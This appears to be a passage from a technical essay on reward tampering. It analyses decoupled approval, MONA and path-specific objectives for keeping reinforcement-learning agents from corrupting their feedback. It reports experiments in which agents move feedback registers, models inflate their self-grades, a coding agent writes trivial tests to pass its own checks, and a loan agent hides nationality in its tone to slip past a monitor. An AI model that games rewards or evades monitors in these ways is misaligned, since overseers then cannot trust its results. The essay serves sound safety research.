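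The main kind of register has a base block and an offset block, and the distance between them along one axis encodes a number. To store a 3, the feedback program places the offset block 3 units from the base block's original position. If the agent pushes the offset block 5 units farther away, the stored number becomes 8 until the program writes the next one. If the agent instead pushes the base block 20 units in the other direction, the stored number becomes 23, and every later number is also 20 too high because the program keeps measuring from the original position.

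A displaced base block fits the assumption of additive corruption exactly, but an agent that carries the offset block to a fixed place overwrites the feedback instead of adding to it. The calculation for DA-PG extends to this case because an overwritten reading is the same for every query, so its average effect on the update is again zero. On average, the agent doesn't learn to tamper from that step, but it doesn't learn the task either, and if it overwrote every reading, it could never learn the task.

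### Results of the Unlock Door experiment

In the Unlock Door task, the agent moves through a large room with small apples worth 1 point each. Standing on a sensor unlocks the door to another room, which contains a large apple worth 10 points. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small ones first.

For this experiment, Uesato and colleagues first trained an agent whose true rewards arrived through a secure channel, then used its learned action values as the approver in place of a person. The approval for an action was its value minus the average value of all actions in that state. This approver was *tampering-agnostic*, meaning it was not designed to penalize the agent for moving a register.

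They counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the number the feedback program had written. This measure includes accidents, such as bumping into a register on the way to an apple. Kumar and colleagues have no principled way to separate accidental from deliberate corruption, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline. Here the baseline is the agent with secure feedback, which has nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

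| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval without decoupling, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning (DA-QL) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval without decoupling, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient (DA-PG) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the registers and carried them around, ignoring the apples. The agents that learned from approval without decoupling mostly did the task, but threw or carried a register when they came across one. DA-QL walked past the registers.

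Most of the drop in tampering from 78% comes from replacing reward with approval and looking only one step ahead. Decoupling then reduces tampering by another 14 percentage points for Q-learning and 12 for the policy gradient, which brings DA-PG down to the secure agent's level. Uesato and colleagues suggest that DA-QL stays above that level because neural networks may weaken the correction for rare queries.

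Each figure averages 5,000 episodes from each of only two training runs. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for the standard agents, whose rates varied by 20 points across three runs. The effect of decoupling on tampering is much larger than this variation. But the policy gradient's gain in return, from 13.4 to 13.7, is smaller than the variation in mean returns, which could differ by almost 1 point between runs.

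Uesato and colleagues also tested the theory on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and 4 actions. The corruption was larger in scale than the rewards. They counted a run as successful if the agent earned more than 80% of the approver's true return. DA-PG succeeded on all 1,000, while the policy gradient without decoupling succeeded on 35%. The agent without decoupling observed higher approval on average, but its true approval was lower.

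These experiments make the supervisor's job look easier than it would be. The approver had learned the task from secure rewards, which a designer who needs decoupled approval doesn't have. Training took about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. With earlier approval methods, agents learned the Atari game Bowling from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but Uesato and colleagues expect decoupled approval to be harder to give, because the supervisor has to imagine what would follow from an action the agent doesn't take.

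### Decoupled feedback since 2020

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model with decoupled approval. The method would be simple to add to an agent that writes and runs code. At each step, the model would sample two commands, run one and ask a reviewer about the other. The reviewer would have to judge that other command without seeing its output.

Later work mostly places decoupled approval in a wider family of methods. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compares training language models on correct final answers with training them on correct reasoning steps. It describes the decoupled algorithms as "a particularly pure version of process-based feedback" and argues that feedback on individual actions avoids the incentive to tamper, because later changes in a user's preferences don't affect an earlier action's rating. But a model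 that solves school math problems has no opportunity to tamper, so the experiments can't test this argument. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) treats decoupled approval as a special case of a method for removing causal paths from an objective. *MONA* (2025) also combines approval with a short planning horizon, but the overseer rates the action the agent takes.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, use the word "decoupling" for a different remedy. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own work. In one condition the grade was the reward, while in another the models still graded themselves but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy.

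The difference was largest when the models wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. With the grade as the reward, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With the external measure as the reward, accuracy was about 0.20. The models' grades still exceeded their accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Africa and Ting removed the tampering incentive by replacing the corruptible signal with a secure one. Decoupled approval is meant for cases where there is no secure signal.

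Independent sampling would not solve a problem found in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward model learns from comparisons between the language model's own answers. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either good answers that mention "AI" or poor answers that don't. Another language model, GPT-4.1, then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness.

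When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in 41.21% of the training pairs, the preferred answer contained the keyword and the rejected one did not, while the reverse was true in only 0.12%. A survey of human raters showed the same pattern. The reward model then preferred the answer with the keyword in 76.9% of otherwise similar pairs, and further training raised the share of answers containing it from 19.4% to 100%. Under a milder form of selection, Hahm and colleagues found the same kind of amplification for brand promotion, sexism and statements favoring the model's own preservation. Existing countermeasures did not fully remove the problem without making the answers worse.

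In terms of the corrupt-feedback setting, the ranked answers are all queries. No executed action can distort the ranking, so there is nothing to decouple. The unwanted influence comes from the content of the queries, because the model determines which features appear together in the answers that people compare. The proof for DA-PG assumes that the supervisor's approval is accurate for each query and that the update uses it directly. A reward model that generalizes from a biased set of queries breaks this assumption even if nobody tampers with the ratings.

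## Measure the leak when queries and executed actions are correlated

In decoupled approval, corruption cancels out of the average update only because the agent draws its query independently of the action it executes. A bug in the sampling code, or a supervisor who has already seen what the action did, can make the query and action partly dependent. The agent then learns partly from true approval and partly from its own influence on the feedback. We can calculate how much dependence it takes before training favors tampering.

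### A query that sometimes copies the action

The following model is an illustration, not a published theorem. At each step the program copies the executed action into the query with probability $\rho$, the query-action correlation. Otherwise it draws the query independently from the same policy. Let $\bar c(a)$ be the average offset that executing action $a$ adds to the feedback. The expected corruption, given that the agent asks about $k$, is

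$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid k] = \rho\,\bar c(k) + (1-\rho)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\bar c(a).$$

The second term is the same for every query, so it drops out of the average update as before. This leaves

$$\sum_k \pi(k \mid s)\,\bigl[\delta(s,k) + \rho\,\bar c(k)\bigr]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s).$$

Training follows true approval plus $\rho$ times the expected corruption. It favors tampering over working when

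$$\rho > \frac{\delta(s,\text{work}) - \delta(s,\text{tamper})}{\bar c(\text{tamper}) - \bar c(\text{work})}.$$

For the digital assistant that flatters its user, the average update is $-0.16 + 1.6\rho$, which changes sign at $\rho = 0.1$. Like the planner's threshold $C/G$, this threshold is a loss divided by a gain.

Uesato and colleagues use an even simpler example with the same numbers. There are two states, and each action moves the agent to one of them. The supervisor's approval is 1 for moving to the first state and 0 for moving to the second, but in the second state every rating arrives 10 points too high. The approval gap is 1 and the corruption gap is 10, so the preference again flips at $\rho = 0.1$:

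| $\rho$ | Desired action: $\delta + \rho\bar c$ | Corrupting action: $\delta + \rho\bar c$ | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | desired action |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | desired action |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | neither |
| 0.20 | 1 | 2 | corrupting action |
| 1 (no decoupling) | 1 | 10 | corrupting action |

In this model the threshold depends on how reliably tampering works and on the size of the offset, but not on how often the agent tampers at the start. If the corrupting action reached the second state only 20% of the time, and the desired action never did, the corruption gap would be $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ and the threshold would rise to 0.5. With reliable tampering and an offset of 1,000 points, the threshold would fall to 0.001.

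The formula for $\mathbb{E}[c \mid k]$ also shows that the design requires the expected corruption to be the same whatever the agent asks about. Drawing the query and the executed action independently achieves this if the corruption doesn't depend on the query, but always asking about an action the agent didn't take does not. Suppose the assistant can book a flight, with an approval of 1, or do nothing, with an approval of 0, and that a booking puts the user in a good mood that adds 10 points to the next rating. If the assistant only asks about the action it didn't take, every question about doing nothing follows a booking and gets a rating of 10, while every question about booking follows doing nothing and gets a rating of 1. If both actions start out equally likely, the average update makes the assistant book less, even without any tampering.

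No published experiment appears to have varied $\rho$ directly. The nearest figures come from language models and concern a different correlation, between an unwanted trait and answer quality. Hahm and colleagues trained a model whose answers containing the keyword "AI" were only slightly better than the others. When they kept the answer that the resulting reward model rated highest out of 16, the share with the keyword rose from 11.0% to 33.2%. The share didn't rise when the two kinds of answer were about equally good. In another test, they mixed biased comparisons into an ordinary dataset, and the keyword spread about as much when these made up 5% of the data as when the dataset was fully biased. These experiments don't give a value for $\rho$, but they make it risky to assume that a correlation of a few percent is harmless.

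### Independent draws from a changing policy

Over a whole training run, the agent's queries and actions can be correlated even with a perfect random number generator. At each step the agent draws its action and its query separately, but it draws both from its current policy. When the policy favors tampering, the agent tends both to tamper and to ask about tampering, and the same holds for the task. The changing policy is therefore a confounder, a common cause of both the actions and the queries.

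Suppose an agent in the two-state example spends half of its training with a 90% chance of choosing the corrupting action and the other half with a 10% chance. Its average feedback is then:

| Part of training | Average offset | Queries about the corrupting action | Queries about the desired action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% corrupting | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 10% corrupting | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both, pooled | 5 | 8.2 | 2.8 |

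In each half, the desired action gets 1 point more, as the supervisor intended. In the pooled data, the corrupting action gets 5.4 points more, because nine out of ten queries about it come from the half with high offsets. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds in every group reverses in the pooled data.

For a learner that averages over all its past queries, we can convert this into an equivalent $\rho$. If the probability of the corrupting action has mean $m$ and variance $v$ over training, then

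$$\rho_{\text{eq}} = \frac{v}{m(1-m)}.$$

Here the equivalent $\rho$ is $0.16/0.25 = 0.64$, and the formula for a copied query gives the same advantage, $0.64 \times 10 - 1 = 5.4$. Much smaller swings also reach the threshold of 0.1, such as a policy that alternates between 34% and 66%, which has an equivalent $\rho$ of 0.102.

Q-learning is vulnerable to this problem because each entry in its table is a running average of past feedback. Uesato and colleagues showed this by running DA-QL, the Q-learning version of decoupled approval, without its adjustment for rare queries. The value of the desired action climbed steadily until it overtook the value of the corrupting action, then suddenly dropped, and the cycle repeated. The corrupting action had the higher value on almost all steps.

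To see why, take the moment just after the desired action has moved ahead, with both values near 10. The agent now executes and asks about the desired action 90% of the time, so the average offset is only 1:

| Action | Chance of a query | Average observed approval | Average change without correction | Average change with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired | 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 × (2 − 10) = −7.2 | 2 − 10 = −8 |
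| Corrupting | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 × (1 − 10) = −0.9 | 1 − 10 = −9 |

The changes are multiples of the learning rate. Both values are now too high, but without the correction the desired action's value falls eight times as fast as the corrupting action's, because the agent asks about it more often. The corrupting action soon has the higher value again, and the agent goes back to it. The agent then seldom asks about the desired action, so its value takes a long time to recover.

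DA-QL's correction, which divides the learning rate by the query's probability, is a form of *importance sampling*. As the last column shows, the corrupting action's value falls faster with this correction, so the desired action keeps the higher value.

The method requires the exact probability of each query at the time the agent made it. That probability must also stay above a minimum, since otherwise a very rare query could move its entry past the observed value. The policy-gradient version, DA-PG, already includes the division by probability, because its score is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$.

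### What happens without the correction

Uesato and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times on the two-state example. For the Q-learning runs they drew the starting values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and they gave the policy-gradient agents the same random starts. They counted the runs in which the agent favored the desired action on more than 80% of steps:

| Algorithm | Runs that favored the desired action |
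|---|---|
| DA-QL with the correction | 98% |
| DA-QL without the correction | 15% |
| Q-learning from approval, without decoupling | 0% |
| DA-PG | 95% |
| Policy gradient from approval, without decoupling | 0% |

In the other 2% of runs with the correction, DA-QL still favored the desired action on more than half the steps. DA-PG failed in runs with very unfavorable starts, where the agent explored too little to discover the desired action.

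Without the correction, the outcome depended on the starting values. When Uesato and colleagues set the initial value of the desired action to 0 and that of the corrupting action to −1, the uncorrected algorithm could learn the task. An agent that rarely tampers at first rarely receives inflated feedback, so the confounding can stay weaker than the difference in true approval. Q-learning without decoupling learned to tamper even from these starting values, because every corrupting action it tried brought a high rating for that same action.

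The correction also mattered in the 3D Unlock Door task:

| Agent in Unlock Door | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Approval without decoupling, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| DA-QL without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| DA-QL with the correction | 12% | 11.9 |

Separate draws removed 7 percentage points of tampering, and the correction removed another 7. In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the agent tampered more often with the correction (3% of episodes) than without it (1%). This is weak evidence against the correction, because the difference is within the variation between training runs. Uesato and colleagues had also trained the approver in that task to penalize tampering, so even the agent without decoupling tampered in only 1% of episodes.

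An experiment with no separate queries produced the same kind of confounding. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more on the current step but reduces the next step's reward by a point. The agent counts only immediate reward, so it should defect. But its previous move usually matches its present one, so it mostly sees cooperation after cooperation and defection after defection, and cooperating appears to earn more. In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning cooperated most of the time, with almost equal values for the two moves. Longer runs of 50,000 steps didn't fix this. Without a specially chosen start, however, the agent always learned to defect.

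The remedy in that experiment was to rotate several learners through parallel copies of the environment, so that each faced the consequences of another learner's last move. With this rotation, no run settled on cooperation. Similarly, a designer could pair each agent's queries with feedback that a different agent may have corrupted. This would not help if the agents were copies of one policy, because their actions would still be correlated.

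### A version of Newcomb's problem

The two-state example has the structure of Newcomb's problem from decision theory. An agent can take a closed box alone, or take both it and a second box that holds a small sum. A predictor has already put a large sum in the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the second box. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) models this as a problem in which the reward depends on the agent's policy as well as its action. There, taking both boxes gives a reward 5 higher than taking one under any fixed policy, but an agent that always takes one box gets 10 and an agent that always takes both gets 5.

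In decoupled approval, a query about the desired action likewise receives an approval 1 higher than a query about the corrupting action under any fixed policy. Yet an agent that always tampers observes an approval of 10, while one that never tampers observes 1. The designer wants the agent to choose the desired action, which corresponds to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Bell and colleagues prove that an agent that learns action values can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one that takes only actions with the highest expected reward given that policy. The theorem assumes that the values become accurate if the policy settles, and that the agent eventually almost always picks the action with the highest value. In the two-state example, always choosing the desired action is the only ratifiable policy, so an agent that meets these conditions can't settle on tampering. But the uncorrected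 agent can keep switching back and forth, and spend nearly all of a finite training run tampering.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes Bell and colleagues' results as a reason to evaluate whole policies more directly instead of only learning action values. An agent that judges whole policies gets the large sum in Newcomb's problem. But if it judges them by observed approval in the two-state example, it tampers, because the tampering policy scores 10 and the desired one scores 1. Decoupling protects an algorithm that compares queries under the same policy, but not one that compares policies by their average feedback.

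Engineers make the second kind of comparison whenever they choose among trained agents. If they keep the checkpoint with the highest average approval, or tune the learning rate to maximize it, they select for tampering even when every update inside the training run is correct. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, ordinary policy-gradient agents almost never cooperated, but large populations often did when an outer process repeatedly replaced weaker agents with copies of stronger ones. Rotating the agents reduced cooperation but didn't always eliminate it. With 10 agents and a selection at every step, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

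### Actions that raise only their own ratings

Independent draws also fail when the corruption depends on the query. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it raises the feedback specifically for queries about that action. For example, flattering a user may lead them to rate flattery higher but not flight bookings.

Suppose that executing such a self-favoring action adds a bonus $b$ to queries about it and nothing to other queries. If the agent executes the action with probability $p$, a query about it receives an average bonus of $bp$, even though the agent draws the query independently. Write $g$ for the amount by which the supervisor prefers the alternative. With two actions and a single logistic parameter for $p$, the average update is

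$$p(1-p)(bp - g).$$

For $b = 10$ and $g = 1$, training reinforces the self-favoring action once $p$ exceeds 0.1:

| Current probability $p$ | Average bonus $bp$ | Average update | Direction of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.024 | toward the alternative |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.160 | toward the self-favoring action |
| 0.50 | 5 | 1.000 | toward the self-favoring action |

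With the same supervisor and code, an agent that starts with a 0.05 probability of flattery tends to give it up, while one that starts at 0.2 tends toward constant flattery. Bell and colleagues' coordination game, in which an agent plays against a copy of its own policy, has the same structure. Each player gets 2 points if both choose $a$, 1 point if both choose $b$, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing $a$, always choosing $b$, and choosing $a$ one-third of the time are all ratifiable. The corresponding policies in the flattery example are constant flattery, no flattery, and a mixture with flattery at exactly 0.1. That mixture is a tipping point because a small change in either direction grows.

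Starting below the tipping point doesn't guarantee that $p$ stays there, because single updates are much larger than the average update. At $p = 0.08$, the agent both flatters and asks about flattery on 0.64% of steps. With a learning rate of 0.03, one such step raises $p$ from 0.08 to just over 0.10. A smaller learning rate makes $p$ less likely to cross the tipping point by chance.

A correlation between queries and actions lowers the tipping point further. If the program also copies the action with probability $\rho$, the average bonus becomes $b[\rho + (1-\rho)p]$. With $\rho = 0.05$, training reinforces flattery once $p$ exceeds 0.053, about half the earlier value. With $\rho \geq 0.1$, training reinforces flattery if the starting policy ever flatters.

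For a language model, the relevant $p$ may be the combined probability of a family of actions. Suppose the assistant has 20 flattering phrases and uses each 1% of the time. If each phrase raised only its own rating, all of them would be far below the tipping point. But if a flattered user gives every flattering phrase 10 extra points, the relevant probability is their combined 20%, and training reinforces them all.

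Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupled approval can still avoid tampering, with high probability, if the chance of choosing a self-favoring action stays small at every step, but they leave the proof to future work. The calculation supports this for an agent trained from scratch in an environment where tampering is hard to discover by chance. It is less encouraging for a model that has already learned to tamper elsewhere.

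### Finding the correlation in a real system

Shared random seeds are the simplest source of correlation. If the program draws the action and the query from two random number generators with the same seed, the draws can match at every step, which makes $\rho$ equal to 1. If it resets the seeds only at the start of each episode, the draws may match only for the first steps.

To estimate $\rho$, we can count how often the query equals the action. Independent draws match with probability $q = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)^2$. If the observed share of matches is $M$, then

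$$\hat\rho = \frac{M - q}{1 - q}.$$

For a policy with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, $q$ is 0.52. A match rate of 54.4% over 10,000 steps gives an estimate of 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.01. The estimate becomes unreliable when the policy almost always picks the same action, because nearly all draws then match anyway. A dummy policy with 100 equally likely actions is a better test of the sampling code, because 10,000 draws reduce the standard error to 0.001.

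Shared parameters are harder to check. An agent with a memory may draw its query after the network has processed the executed action. A language model that writes two commands in one answer conditions the second on the first. We can test for this dependence by overriding the executed action at random and recording what the agent asks about next. If it asks about deleting files 12% of the time after a deletion and 8% of the time after other commands, the difference of 0.04 is the $\rho$ for that action. The match count could miss this dependence if the second command were similar but not identical to the first.

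Shared parameters also weaken the importance-sampling correction. An update to a table changes one entry, but an update to a neural network also changes the values of other actions, so the correction no longer guarantees that values move equally on average. Uesato and colleagues suspected that this happened in Unlock Door.

Many systems train repeatedly on stored experience, which brings back the confounding from a changing policy. Late ratings have the same effect because they answer an earlier policy's queries. The log should therefore include the probability that each query had when the agent made it. We can then compute the correlation between asking about an action and executing it over the whole log, first with equal weights and then with each query weighted by the inverse of its probability. In the example with two halves of training, the correlation is 0.64 with equal weights and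 0 with inverse-probability weights. If the second correlation is not close to zero, something other than the changing policy links the draws.

The check should use the samples that training selects. Some systems replay experiences more often if the feedback was surprising. Since the surprise depends on both the query and the corruption, this selection can make the two correlated even when they are independent in the full log.

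Supervisors can create a correlation even when the code is correct. They have to judge actions whose results they never see, so someone may try to help by showing them what the executed action did. A supervisor who has just watched a risky command succeed may then rate a similar command in the query more highly. This makes the rating depend on the executed action, which the theory excludes.

We can measure this effect by giving reviewers the same queries after randomly chosen executed actions. The average ratings might be:

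| Executed action | Rating of the safe command | Rating of the risky command |
|---|---|---|
| Safe command | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Risky command | 8.0 | 6.5 |

Executing the risky command raises the safe command's rating by 1 point and its own by 2.5. The shared point cancels if the draws are independent, and the remaining 1.5 points are the self-favoring bonus $b$. The reviewers otherwise prefer the safe command by 3 points, so with independent draws the bonus can't reverse the preference even at $p = 1$. If they preferred it by only 1 point, the preference would reverse once $p$ exceeded about 0.67. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, 400 ratings in each of the four cells give an estimate of $b$ with a standard error of 0.2 points.

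We can measure the combined effect of all these sources in a test environment that records both the supervisor's feedback and what the agent observes. REALab, which Kumar and colleagues offer as a unit test for tampering, records both. We freeze the policy, multiply the corruption at each step by the score of the query, and take the average. This gives the part of the average update that comes from corruption, and the same calculation with the true feedback gives the legitimate part. For the flattering assistant with $\rho = 0.05$, the two parts are 0.08 and −0.16, so corruption cancels half of the legitimate update. Over 10,000 steps, the standard error of the corruption part is about 0.02. Because the policy is frozen, this test can't detect confounding over time, so the replay log still needs its own check.

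## Check what short-horizon and path-specific objectives leave open

Decoupled approval also makes the agent short-sighted, and in the Unlock Door experiment, approval and short-sightedness together accounted for most of the drop in tampering. *Myopic optimization* trains an agent to choose each action for its immediate feedback. In a causal influence diagram, this removes every path from an action to a utility that runs through a later time step. A *path-specific objective* lets the agent plan ahead but ignores any effect that reaches the reward through a protected variable. Both methods can leave some of the influence they are meant to remove.

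### Tampering when the chance comes up

In REALab, Uesato and colleagues found that agents trained on approval without decoupling tampered if and only if their route through the task brought them to a register. According to Kumar and colleagues, such an agent doesn't look for registers, but when it is beside one, it picks each move for the largest immediate effect on the observed feedback.

Suppose a step toward an apple earns 1 point of approval, a step toward a register earns none, and pushing the register adds 10 points to the next reading. The register is two steps away. An agent that adds up three steps expects 0 + 0 + 10 = 10 points from going to the register and 3 from going for the apples, so it goes to the register. A myopic agent compares only the next step's points, 0 against 1, and goes for the apples. If it later reaches the register while collecting apples, it compares 10 with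 1 and pushes the register.

Uesato and colleagues conclude that myopia may be enough without decoupling if every opportunity to tamper is far from the routes an optimal policy follows, and if the supervisor does not approve of steps that happen to lead to such an opportunity. Whether a task meets the first condition depends on how closely the feedback mechanism is tied to the work. A robot that moves boxes may never need to go near its supervisor, but an assistant that talks with its supervisor can influence the feedback at every step.

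The condition also depends on how much a single action can do. If "move the register" is one command and a lower-level controller carries out all three moves, the myopic agent compares 10 points with 3 and tampers. Uesato and colleagues expect real systems to use such high-level actions, because people find them easier to judge than individual motor commands. They see this as a reason to add decoupling.

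A nearly myopic agent can still have an incentive to tamper. With a discount factor of 0.1 instead of 0, three steps toward apples are worth 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.11 points, and a push on the third step is worth a hundredth of its offset. The agent therefore goes to the register if the offset exceeds 111 points. Leaving a learned estimate of the next state's value in the training target has a similar effect.

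### Far-sighted approval for a short-sighted agent

A myopic agent needs some other source of foresight. *MONA*, whose title stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", gets it from an overseer. In state $s_i$ the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

$$r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a).$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a program or another model, but must not base the estimate on the action's actual results.

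The paper's theorem, which applies the path criterion to this objective, shows that when the agent chooses $a_i$, it has an incentive to control the current step's state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. It can therefore still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer, which the Google DeepMind researchers call single-step reward hacking. *Multi-step* reward hacking needs at least two steps that are necessary together but insufficient individually, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting its absence. The researchers use "reward hacking" to mean both tampering and exploiting a badly specified reward function.

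They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, and gave both the same supervision.

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An automatic grader rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. The program's reward was mainly the share of its own tests that it passed. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. After about 500 training steps, ordinary training produced trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, the agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA agents received less observed reward but did better on separate, high-quality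 tests. Both agents had tried writing trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

The second environment used the same language model to process loan applications. The agent first summarized an application, and a monitor penalized any reference to nationality. The agent then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

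The MONA agent reached about this limit. The ordinary agent exceeded it by describing the same finances more favorably for Welsh applicants than for English ones, without setting off the monitor. Changing only the nationality in the applications sharply reduced the ordinary agent's reward but did not change the MONA agent's. The monitor mattered little, since the ordinary agent still encoded nationality in its tone when the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty.

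The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is the closest to reward tampering. On a 4×4 grid, the agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It gets 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. With an accurate approver and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. When MONA training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent learned to stop blocking it. This suggests that the method changes which behavior training reinforces, not just which behavior the agent tries.

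*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirms this contrast using the original team's public release, so the result is more a check of the original analysis than new evidence. The original team also built a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions. Ordinary training was supposed to lead them to collude, but they settled on competitive bidding with both ordinary training and MONA, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion.

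### Approval that looks at outcomes

An overseer who finds it hard to predict an action's consequences may want to wait and see what happens. The researchers tested a version of this idea in the loan environment by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model, letting it make the decision, and using the resulting reward as approval. The trained agent couldn't coordinate with its later self, because the decision maker never changed. But it learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model, and nationality again determined the decisions.

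The researchers rank ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| Basis of the approval | How a hack can earn approval |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | the single action misleads the overseer |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | the overseer mistakes a harmful step for a useful one |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | traders foresee the hack's high reward and don't mention the hack |
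| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | the agent nudges the overseer into completing the hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | any hack, as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments used the second method. Further down the table, the approval for the first action depends increasingly on the later reward, which gradually restores the path that myopia cut.

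We can calculate how much of this dependence is enough in an invented case based on Camera Dropbox. Suppose pushing a box straight into the hole takes 6 steps, for a total of 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. Blocking the camera first delays the first box to step 10 and the second to step 16. An overseer who doesn't see the trick forecasts one box either way, so blocking gets 0.90. If the agent plays the episode out, blocking actually earns 2 − 0.16 = 1.84. Let $\kappa$ be the weight of the actual outcome in the approval. Blocking then scores

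$$(1-\kappa)\times 0.90 + \kappa\times 1.84 = 0.90 + 0.94\,\kappa,$$

and going straight scores 0.94 whatever $\kappa$ is. The agent blocks the camera if $\kappa$ exceeds $0.04/0.94$, or about 0.043. This is the threshold $C/G$ again, with a tampering cost of 0.04 and a tampering gain of 0.94. An overseer who recognized the trick and took off a full point for it would raise the threshold to about 0.54. But the method is meant for tricks that the overseer doesn't recognize, and for those an approval that is 5% outcome can already be too much.

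Lengthening the horizon restores the path in a different way. A designer can let the agent count the rewards of the next $M$ steps and rely on approval after that. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons made blocking more common, although they also helped the agent do the task when the approval was noisy. When blocking the camera took several boxes instead of one, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. In a real system, nobody knows in advance how many steps the shortest hack takes.

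No theorem guarantees that a shorter horizon means less hacking. The researchers give a small decision problem in which a one-step agent earns 91 points and a two-step agent earns −91, because the choice that looks good after one step is also the best in the long run. Similarly, a short-sighted agent can stumble into the first half of a hack because that step earns reward on its own, and then be close enough to complete it. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than an agent searching for hacks. That seems right for elaborate schemes, but less so when the register is right beside the agent's route.

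### Protecting one variable

Myopia removes both useful and harmful foresight. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* describes a narrower fix. The designer divides the state into an ordinary part $S$ and a protected part $Z$, which the paper calls *delicate*. A variable belongs in $Z$ if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately, such as a user's political beliefs or the implementation of a reward function.

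The agent then compares each action $a$ with a default action $\bar a$. Let $\pi$ be the policy that the agent expects to follow later, and $Z_{\bar a}$ the values that the protected variable would have taken after the default action. Up to a constant, the objective is the expected total reward

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}\,\bigr].$$

The agent calculates how much reward $a$ would bring if the ordinary state responded to $a$ but the protected variable $Z$ behaved as if the agent had done $\bar a$. This calculation includes no path from the action to $Z$, so the agent has no incentive to control $Z$.

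This is a counterfactual quantity, and beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't determine it. A trial with $a$ reveals how the protected variable responds to $a$, and a trial with $\bar a$ reveals the alternative. The objective combines the ordinary state from one trial with the protected variable from the other, under the same chance events. A simulator can replay those events. Elsewhere the designer needs further assumptions or one of these stand-ins for $Z_{\bar a}$:

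| Stand-in | Value given to the protected variable | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | what it would become under a trusted policy | a simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | what a simple rule predicts from its present value | knowledge of how it normally changes |
| Fixed state | its present value | a record of that value, and little natural change |

Current-reward-function optimization uses the last stand-in, with the reward parameter as the protected variable. The counterfactual agent, which learns from the answer its safe policy would have received, uses the first. All three stand-ins can be inaccurate without creating a tampering incentive, as long as their values don't depend on anything the agent's action influences. Inaccuracy makes the agent plan badly, but such a dependence would restore the causal path that the fix cut.

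### A person on the path

The paper illustrates the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns 1 point by taking the long path and 10 by taking the short one, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river.

| Plan | Actual reward | Reward with the person held on the path |
|---|---|---|
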